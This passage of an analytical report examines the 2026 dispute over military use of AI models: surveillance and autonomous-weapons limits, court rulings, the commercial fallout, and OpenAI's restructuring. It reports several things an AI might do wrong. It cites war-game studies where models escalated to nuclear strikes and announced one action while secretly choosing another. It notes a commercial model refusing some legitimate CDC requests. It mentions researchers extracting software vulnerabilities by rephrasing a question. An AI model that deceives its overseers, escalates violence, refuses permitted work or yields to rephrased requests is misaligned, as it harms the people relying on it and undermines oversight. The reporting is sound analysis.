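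The government can also point out that the law already restrains it. Intelligence agencies have rules on how they may collect, keep and search Americans' data, and Congress can forbid the purchases. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill that would have required a court order for many of these purchases, but the Senate did not pass it. The vote supports Amodei's point that the practice worries both parties. But Congress had considered restricting the purchases and had not done so, which means Anthropic was asking for a limit that elected lawmakers had not imposed.

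The amendments of 2 March weaken the Pentagon's case for insisting on "any lawful use", because within days of refusing any limits beyond the law, it accepted OpenAI's limit on purchased data. The new clauses cover only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so they may not protect Americans whose messages turn up in a search aimed at foreigners. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon would break them by searching a bulk dataset for a few foreign suspects when most of the people in it are American. And the agreement binds only the Pentagon, not immigration officers or the FBI, who deal more with people inside the country.

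### Why the limit protects only Americans

Both labs accept foreign intelligence work, and neither lab's terms forbid mass surveillance of people abroad. OpenAI's wording may not cover everyone in the United States either, because in American surveillance law a "U.S. person" is mainly a citizen or permanent resident. Tourists and foreign students usually don't qualify.

There are some good reasons to treat domestic and foreign surveillance differently. A government can arrest, tax and prosecute people on its own territory, and it can use surveillance to cripple the opposition at the next election. It has much less power over people abroad. An intelligence agency also can't use a warrant to get a suspect's phone records from a hostile government, so it has to rely on methods that would be unacceptable at home.

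These reasons justify different rules for foreigners, but they do not justify having no limits. The need to spy on a foreign missile programme is a reason to watch the people who run it, not to record a whole population. The United States also treats some foreigners more violently than it treats most Americans, since it may use intercepted calls to choose targets for air strikes. Under Pettit's account of freedom, these foreigners are worse off than Americans because they cannot vote in American elections and have almost no access to American courts.

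The restriction is especially awkward for labs that promise to benefit humanity. Microsoft, which has no such commitment in its charter, applied a broader rule in 2025 when it cut off some services to Israel's Unit 8200 over the mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. A 2022 US executive order also required the country's signals intelligence to be necessary and proportionate, and to take account of people's privacy regardless of nationality. A lab could adopt a similar standard without giving up foreign intelligence work, though that standard would be harder to negotiate than a ban that protects only voters.

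### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, and OpenAI's contract cites the January 2023 version. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to be in charge of each attack, since a commander may exercise that judgment earlier by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target.

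Senior officials must review most such weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against a sudden barrage of missiles. The Pentagon must also test weapons in realistic conditions to check that they work as intended.

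OpenAI's contract bars its models from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause may rule out very little, because the department's directive on autonomous weapons lets the Pentagon decide what level of human judgement is appropriate. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

OpenAI answers that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, and that its own models run only in the cloud. This is partly right, because an enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and a large model may respond too slowly. But a model in a distant data centre could still control a drone whose link works. A cloud model could also choose targets in advance for simpler software to attack.

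### Reliability

Amodei had already acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons might have legitimate uses. In February, he objected that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but it had not accepted.

As with police searches of large face databases, even an accurate system makes many mistakes when real targets are rare. Suppose a drone's software classifies 99 percent of vehicles correctly and flies over 10,000 of them, of which ten carry enemy fighters. It will correctly flag about ten vehicles and wrongly flag about 100. A person with enough time could discard most of the false alarms, but a fully autonomous drone would attack all of them. Thousands of drones running the same model would also share its blind spots, so an enemy who found a blind spot could exploit it against all of them.

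The risk depends heavily on the setting. Warships at sea have few civilians around them and may have only seconds to stop a missile, so waiting for a person could lead to more deaths than the machine's errors. Those errors are much more dangerous in a town. Amodei's argument is about current models, so it will no longer hold if models become reliable enough.

### Responsibility, dignity and civilian deaths

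Two other objections would remain however good the models became. The first is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a just war requires someone to be answerable for wrongful deaths. If an autonomous weapon destroys a column of surrendering soldiers, there may be no such person. Its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, the commander may have had no way to predict this one, and punishing the machine would be meaningless.

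Armies can narrow the gap by making the commander who launches the weapon answerable for what it does. That is fair if the commander knew the risks and could have chosen another weapon. It is much less fair if superiors ordered the use of a system that nobody could explain, because the commander would be taking the blame for other people's decisions. In ordinary warfare, too, many wrongful deaths that people cause go unpunished. But if an army can't identify who made a mistake, it will find it harder to prevent another.

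Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, raised the objection from dignity in a 2013 report. He thought only a person should decide whether to take a life, because a machine can't understand what death means or show mercy. But existing weapons often leave no room for such consideration either. An artillery crew firing at a map reference knows nothing about the people it kills. A villager might also reasonably prefer a machine that was less likely to kill her family to a soldier who thinks about it first. The objection is more persuasive when the machine replaces a soldier who would have looked at a particular person and could have held fire.

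The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, and it feels no panic or desire for revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. If machines did kill fewer civilians, banning them would lead to civilian deaths that their use could have prevented.

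But an autonomous weapon should be compared with a soldier who has the same software to help, and that soldier may do better than the soldier or the software alone. The number of attacks also matters, as it did with Maven. If autonomous weapons halved the civilian deaths per strike but made strikes so cheap that an army carried out three times as many, total deaths would rise by half. Arkin was also writing about machines that engineers might one day build to obey the laws of war, so his argument offers little support for using today's general-purpose models.

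### Language models in simulated wars

In 2024, before the Pentagon dispute, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in simulations where the models played eight imaginary countries that could negotiate, arm themselves or attack. All five showed some tendency to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are now obsolete, but the experiment's design influenced later work.

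In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted it to test whether models respect the legal duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. Each simulation had six unnamed countries, all run by the same model, in an air war lasting 14 turns. On each turn, a country chose up to three of 30 actions. Five were strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" sites such as power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model played 30 simulations, split equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

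| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The differences in dual-use strikes were not statistically significant, and neither was the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini on civilian strikes. The choice of model mattered more than the region. Drinkall also estimated how many civilians would die in a strike on each civilian or dual-use target, based on three past attacks of the same kind. The estimates ranged from 5 deaths for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 expected deaths per strike in the first four turns of the war to 27.7 in the last five.

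None of the models attacked civilians indiscriminately. If they had chosen at random between civilian and dual-use sites, half of those strikes would have hit civilian ones. The actual share was about 17 percent for Llama, 8 percent for GPT-4o and 6 percent for Gemini. But strikes on hospitals and refugee camps should be close to zero, and even Gemini ordered at least one civilian strike in five of its 30 simulations. Drinkall acknowledged that the list of 30 possible actions may have encouraged aggression because 15 of them were kinds of strike. The study also had no human players, so it can't show whether officers given the same options would have done better.

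Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three newer models in charge of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 games in all. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation replaced chosen actions with more aggressive ones at random moments.

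Each model took a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table converts Payne's percentages into those counts.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

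Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, which escalated attacks or threats that were already extreme. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats usually failed, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have judged it cautious. Payne noted that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he could not completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of other features of those scenarios. The pattern is still a reason not to approve a model for military use after testing it in only one kind of situation.

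Simulated crises are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Payne's models played national leaders, whereas the military mostly wants models to summarise intelligence and draft options for people to review. Some instructions also encouraged boldness, for example by describing one leader as unpredictable or telling a rising power that its chance might not come again. The models may have treated the exercise as a game to win, and nobody in it could die. Drinkall cites a hypothesis that human players are also more likely to use nuclear weapons in highly abstract computer war games.

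The most useful evidence would compare models with people, as did a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that Payne summarises. It compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the situation. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that a model's behaviour varies with the wording, the deadline and the developer. This supports Amodei's claim that current models are unreliable for decisions about force, but only indirectly, because none of the experiments tested a model guiding a weapon towards a target.

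### Who should draw the line

The case for letting the government set the limits begins with accountability, as did Nadella's defence of Microsoft's army contract. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question generals and cut their budgets. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". If a supplier could forbid lawful operations, its managers could limit national defence according to their own views, and the next supplier's managers might have much worse views.

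A military also needs equipment it can depend on. An officer who has built a plan around a model can't stop in the middle of an operation to ask whether the seller approves. With several suppliers, the officer might have to remember several sets of rules, any of which could change under a new owner or chief executive. Anthropic answered that its two exceptions had applied from the start, and that it would keep Claude available while the Pentagon moved to another provider. Soldiers can plan around a known exclusion much more easily than an unexpected one. But people can still disagree about what a word such as "mass" covers, and they might do so at a bad time.

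The appeal to democracy is less convincing for this order, because Congress did not vote on the January strategy. Hegseth issued it himself, and his department also writes the policy on autonomous weapons. The word "lawful" therefore gives the public less control than it seems to, since the officials who want to use a weapon can also rewrite the rules for it.

Sellers have a reasonable claim, as a matter of conscience, to decide what they make and for whom. Anthropic's refusal, like Google's before it, did not stop the government from buying elsewhere, since OpenAI reached its agreement the next day. Using the Defense Production Act to remove safeguards would have taken away Anthropic's freedom to refuse and forced its engineers to choose between resigning and building something they thought dangerous.

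Anthropic's technical knowledge supports its limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on mass surveillance. It knows more than the Pentagon about how often Claude makes mistakes, and a manufacturer that thinks its product is unsafe for a task should warn the customer. But the armed forces know more about the alternatives, so the manufacturer should not necessarily have the final say on how much risk is acceptable in a war. Mass surveillance is troubling because the models are good at it, so Anthropic has to justify that limit with a moral and political judgement about gaps in the law.

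Gaps in the law are a good reason for a temporary limit, but they also give a company wide discretion. A lab with different politics might decide that the law was too generous to an ally and refuse to help defend that country. A seller's limits are easiest to justify when they are narrow and public, apply to every customer of the same kind, and are settled before the customer signs. Anthropic's two exceptions largely meet these conditions, although the company had privately relaxed other rules for selected agencies.

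OpenAI's agreement did not really settle who decides how its models may be used. The Pentagon got "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI kept "full discretion" over the safety software around its models. If that software blocks a lawful request during an operation, the Pentagon will face the same unreliability it complained about with Anthropic. OpenAI could loosen the software to avoid this, but then the limits would depend mostly on the contract's wording.

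### The UN conference of November 2026

A treaty on autonomous weapons could take some of these decisions away from the Pentagon and its suppliers. *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called on governments to make the rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

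The best opportunity for a treaty on autonomous weapons was a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. It ended on 21 November without a decision to negotiate one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and countries will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The conference therefore created no new limit on what "any lawful use" allows.

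The convention has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons.

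*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold publishes his newsletter through Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome.

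Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold concluded that countries wanting binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of bans on land mines and cluster munitions did so in 1997 and 2008 and got their treaties, but neither the United States nor Russia joined.

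## What refusing and accepting military terms has cost since March 2026

There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, so limits on how armies use AI depend largely on national policy and on what suppliers will agree to. Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions in February 2026, and the US government took four measures against it within a week. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, with some limits of its own, and faced a backlash from users and staff.

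### Two designations and two wider bans

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

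One of these laws, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding troops, to address the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the law gives the Pentagon no power over other agencies, or over contractors whose work doesn't involve those systems.

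The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly. Its definition doesn't mention an adversary and covers anyone who might sabotage a product, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. MeriTalk reported in April that the designation under this law stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts. Congress required challenges under the 2018 law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued both there and in San Francisco on 9 March.

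| Measure | What it barred | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Federal agencies from using Anthropic's products | Blocked on 26 March, ruled unlawful on 27 August |
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Blocked on 26 March, ruled unlawful on 27 August |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Blocked on 26 March, ruled unlawful on 27 August |
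| 2018 Act designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude in the department's systems | Upheld on 25 September |

### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin's injunction of 26 March restored the situation that existed before Trump's order, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. In August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, but rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for five agencies, including NASA, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision to drop Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

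Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. Anthropic's limits had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote it after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans, and complained in it that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

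The government also kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin thought officials who really feared sabotage would have done neither.

She also found the fear implausible for technical reasons. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new version, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

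This is strong evidence that the measures went far beyond what security required, but weaker evidence of the motive. On 24 February Hegseth had threatened to designate Anthropic unless it accepted "all lawful uses", so a company that refused quietly might have been treated the same way. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the Pentagon in the Washington case, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

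### The Washington ruling

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail.

The result depended heavily on the word "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took it to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On this reading, a supplier that builds a model to refuse certain tasks may be manipulating it to deny its function. This holds even if the supplier means well, since Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic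 does it".

The appeals court majority upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label even though Anthropic has no remote off switch for Claude. The judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. They also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

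The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. It also found that the lack of advance notice had done no harm. Anthropic had been able to respond after the Pentagon sent its reasons on 19 March, and Hegseth refused to change his mind on 3 June.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law's whole list as covering deceptive and subversive acts, because "manipulate" appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and becoming a national security threat.

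Her warning is hard to dismiss because every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI kept "full discretion" over the safety software around its models. If the Pentagon came to dislike what that software blocked, the majority's definition could cover OpenAI as easily as Anthropic. The majority's point about new versions is stronger, because a customer that needs updates depends on whoever makes them.

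The two rulings do not formally conflict. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition. But the courts disagree about why the government acted.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published that day, predicted that the court would probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the Supreme Court could make the final decision.

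### What refusing cost Anthropic

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The best known was a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million, so the direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size.

The measures against other companies' dealings with Anthropic threatened much more. Anthropic told Lin's court that, if they all stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It feared that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had already switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration,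 which is unrelated to defence.

Anthropic's figure was a worst case, and the company had a reason to make it large, because anyone seeking an emergency order has to show serious harm. Lin's injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, and the judges wrote that the extent of the financial harm was "not fully clear", according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

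The designation that survived may still lose Anthropic more business than its wording suggests. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). A contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that none of its output reached a defence project.

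In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end. It said customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list many risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that these losses have happened.

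Investors did not seem to think the damage was severe. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), at nearly $1 trillion by June. The rise does not show that refusing cost nothing, because Anthropic's other business was growing fast enough to hide a loss of several billion dollars.

Some of Anthropic's trouble with the government in 2026 had a cause other than its dispute with the Pentagon. On 12 June it took its two newest models offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Press reports traced the order to researchers at Amazon, who had got one of the models to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. A customer who became nervous about Anthropic that month may have been reacting to that order. Hegseth linked the two disputes, posting that each passing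 day proved the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic.

### What Anthropic gained

Refusing the military terms made Anthropic much better known. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US downloads of the Claude app rose 37 percent on 27 February and another 51 percent the next day, according to TechCrunch. Claude then topped Apple's US chart of free apps.

Anthropic also announced that its free users had grown by more than 60 percent since January and that its paying subscribers had more than doubled in 2026. The dispute explains only part of this growth. OpenAI announced in January that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT, and Anthropic ran television commercials in February mocking the idea. The two-day jump in downloads is better evidence of the dispute's effect, because it coincided with the break with the Pentagon. But Anthropic earns most of its income from businesses,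 so a popular app makes up for lost contracts only if many of the new users pay.

Anthropic also won support from people who rarely agree. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs for the company and one, Thayer's, for the Pentagon. The supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Many had their own reasons, such as trade associations that feared the government might treat their members the same way. The brief from rivals' employees suggests that refusing may have helped Anthropic recruit, but signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs.

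### What accepting cost OpenAI

Sensor Tower estimated that US deletions of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled from the previous day on 28 February, the day after OpenAI reached its agreement. Few people delete an app on a normal day, so those who deleted it could still be a small share of ChatGPT's users.

The organisers of the QuitGPT boycott claimed in early March that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, but their count included people who had only shared a message or signed up on the website. OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year if all 1.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly plan, or $36 million if one in ten had. OpenAI has not published the value of its classified agreement, but its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon began with a commitment of only about $2 million. Even a fairly small boycott could therefore have cost OpenAI more than its early military work brought in.

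Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees also signed an open letter asking their companies to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. Hers was the most prominent resignation over the deal, and OpenAI saw nothing on the scale of the mass departure its staff threatened in November 2023.

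The backlash changed the contract. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced the amendments of 2 March. Anthropic had tried for months to negotiate a ban on mass domestic surveillance and failed. OpenAI got a partial ban within three days, probably because the Pentagon had just lost one supplier and did not want to lose another. Customers and staff may therefore have more influence just after a deal than a single lab has while negotiating it.

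Google's case is less encouraging for protesters, because the company went ahead with its new Pentagon agreement despite its employees' letter.

### Who took over the work

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. On 15 June the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. It also said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", Roytburg reported. Michael named OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini among the replacements on classified networks and said there had been little disruption, according to MeriTalk.

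Anthropic's replacements accepted terms closer to what the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" with the limits it has published. Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" on classified systems before Anthropic's deadline. In April The Information reported that Google's agreement covered "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly stated that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations, which makes those limits closer to a statement of intent.

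The Pentagon's figure supports the replaceability argument, since the department found substitutes for most of the work in under four months. But the department did not say what it counted as a workflow. Replacing a model used as an office assistant is much easier than replacing one that analysts use to find targets, so the remaining third may have included the hardest and most important work. The department also had a reason to make the change look easy.

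Anthropic had been willing to do nearly all of the work that moved to other companies' models. It refused only two uses, and no public evidence shows whether OpenAI's or Google's models now perform either of them. The transition therefore shows that the Pentagon could replace Claude for ordinary tasks, but not that anyone else has done what Anthropic refused to do, which the replaceability argument depends on.

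The Pentagon relied on rivals' willingness to sell, which it had also helped create. By March 2026, any lab considering refusal had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. If fear of the same treatment keeps a rival from refusing, its readiness to sell is partly a result of the buyer's threats. People who argue that a rival would sell anyway usually treat that readiness as a fact about the market. When it comes partly from threats, it gives a seller a prudent reason to comply but a much weaker moral one.

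Anthropic's refusal may also have made the next refusal less effective. In February the Pentagon depended heavily on Claude for classified work, but it now has several suppliers. A lab that objects in 2027 will find it harder to get its terms accepted, though losing that lab would also harm the armed forces less.

### Claude in the Iran war

American strikes on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) cites press reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude inside Palantir's Maven platform to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed on 12 March that the company was still using Claude. Fox News reported in a headline that the military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict, and that humans made the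 final decisions.

Trump's order allowed six months for the change, although some accounts present this use as defying the ban. He also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during those six months.

The strikes did not necessarily break Anthropic's terms either. The company had ruled out weapons that attack without a human decision, and had accepted other military uses. Its terms therefore allowed a model to suggest targets for an officer to approve, however briefly the officer looked at them. Under Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, Anthropic still contributed to the strikes. How much it contributed depends on how much the officers relied on Claude, which the public doesn't know.

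Anthropic may not know either. Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit", which the company had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic can't read the prompts that military users write. Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security agencies, gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitoring software can't block anything.

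These facts helped Anthropic in court but weaken its ethical position. To show that it could not sabotage the Pentagon, it had to prove that it could not detect or stop a breach of its limits. A fighter jet exporter can at least withhold spare parts, as the United States did to Iran after 1979. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its control over the next version of Claude, and the D.C. Circuit treated that control as part of the security risk.

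Asking how a customer uses a product can also be risky for a supplier. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Under the UN Guiding Principles, firms are supposed to find out how customers use their products, but careful suppliers will learn not to ask if customers treat such questions as disloyalty.

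### The constitution and the military models

The constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude instructs the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Abiri objects that the constitution does not govern the models most likely to receive such a request. It covers Anthropic's "mainline, general-access Claude models", and Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

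Anthropic says in the constitution that some specialised models don't fully fit it, and promises to keep evaluating how such models can meet the constitution's main objectives. The phrase "wouldn't necessarily" leaves open how much of the same training Claude Gov receives, so Abiri goes too far when he treats the whole constitution as irrelevant to military use. But he is right that the limits at issue in February were in the contract, not the constitution.

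There is a practical reason to train military models differently. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Intelligence analysts would face the same kind of refusals, so a military model should be able to discuss dangerous subjects. This does not justify leaving out the instruction about illegitimate power, which an honest commander would seldom have reason to trigger.

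Keeping that instruction would have drawbacks for Anthropic, because the Pentagon said it feared a model that might refuse an order, and the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's earlier refusals against the company. Abiri concludes that legislatures and treaties should settle what military AI may do, since a company's document cannot restrain a government. In the meantime, Anthropic could publish the principles it uses for its military models, so that outsiders could see what it has left out without learning how any agency uses the models.

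## Restructuring, advertising and stock listing, October 2025 to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic argued with the Pentagon over agreements worth at most $200 million each. In the same period they took in hundreds of times as much from investors and customers. OpenAI first removed the cap on investors' returns, which had made its shares harder to sell.

### What replaced the profit cap

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its operating business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, whose returns have no limit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and staff and other investors held the rest. The foundation also got a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The foundation promised to spend $25 billion on health research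 and protecting society from the risks of AI.

Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received nothing until investors and staff had made more than $250 billion. It now gets its share of every dollar paid out. The table sets the old threshold at exactly $250 billion, assigns the nonprofit everything above it, and excludes the warrant and any later share sales.

| Total paid to owners over the company's life | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share at 26 percent |
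|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation does better than before if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, and much worse if it creates the enormous wealth the cap was designed for. But the cap was probably weakening anyway. If the whole threshold had risen by 20 percent a year, as press reports suggested the caps would, it would have passed $1.5 trillion within ten years.

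The foundation appoints and can remove all the company's directors, which is far more power than a 26 percent shareholder normally has. At first, though, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to stop the change. They let it proceed on several conditions:

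- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- A foundation committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
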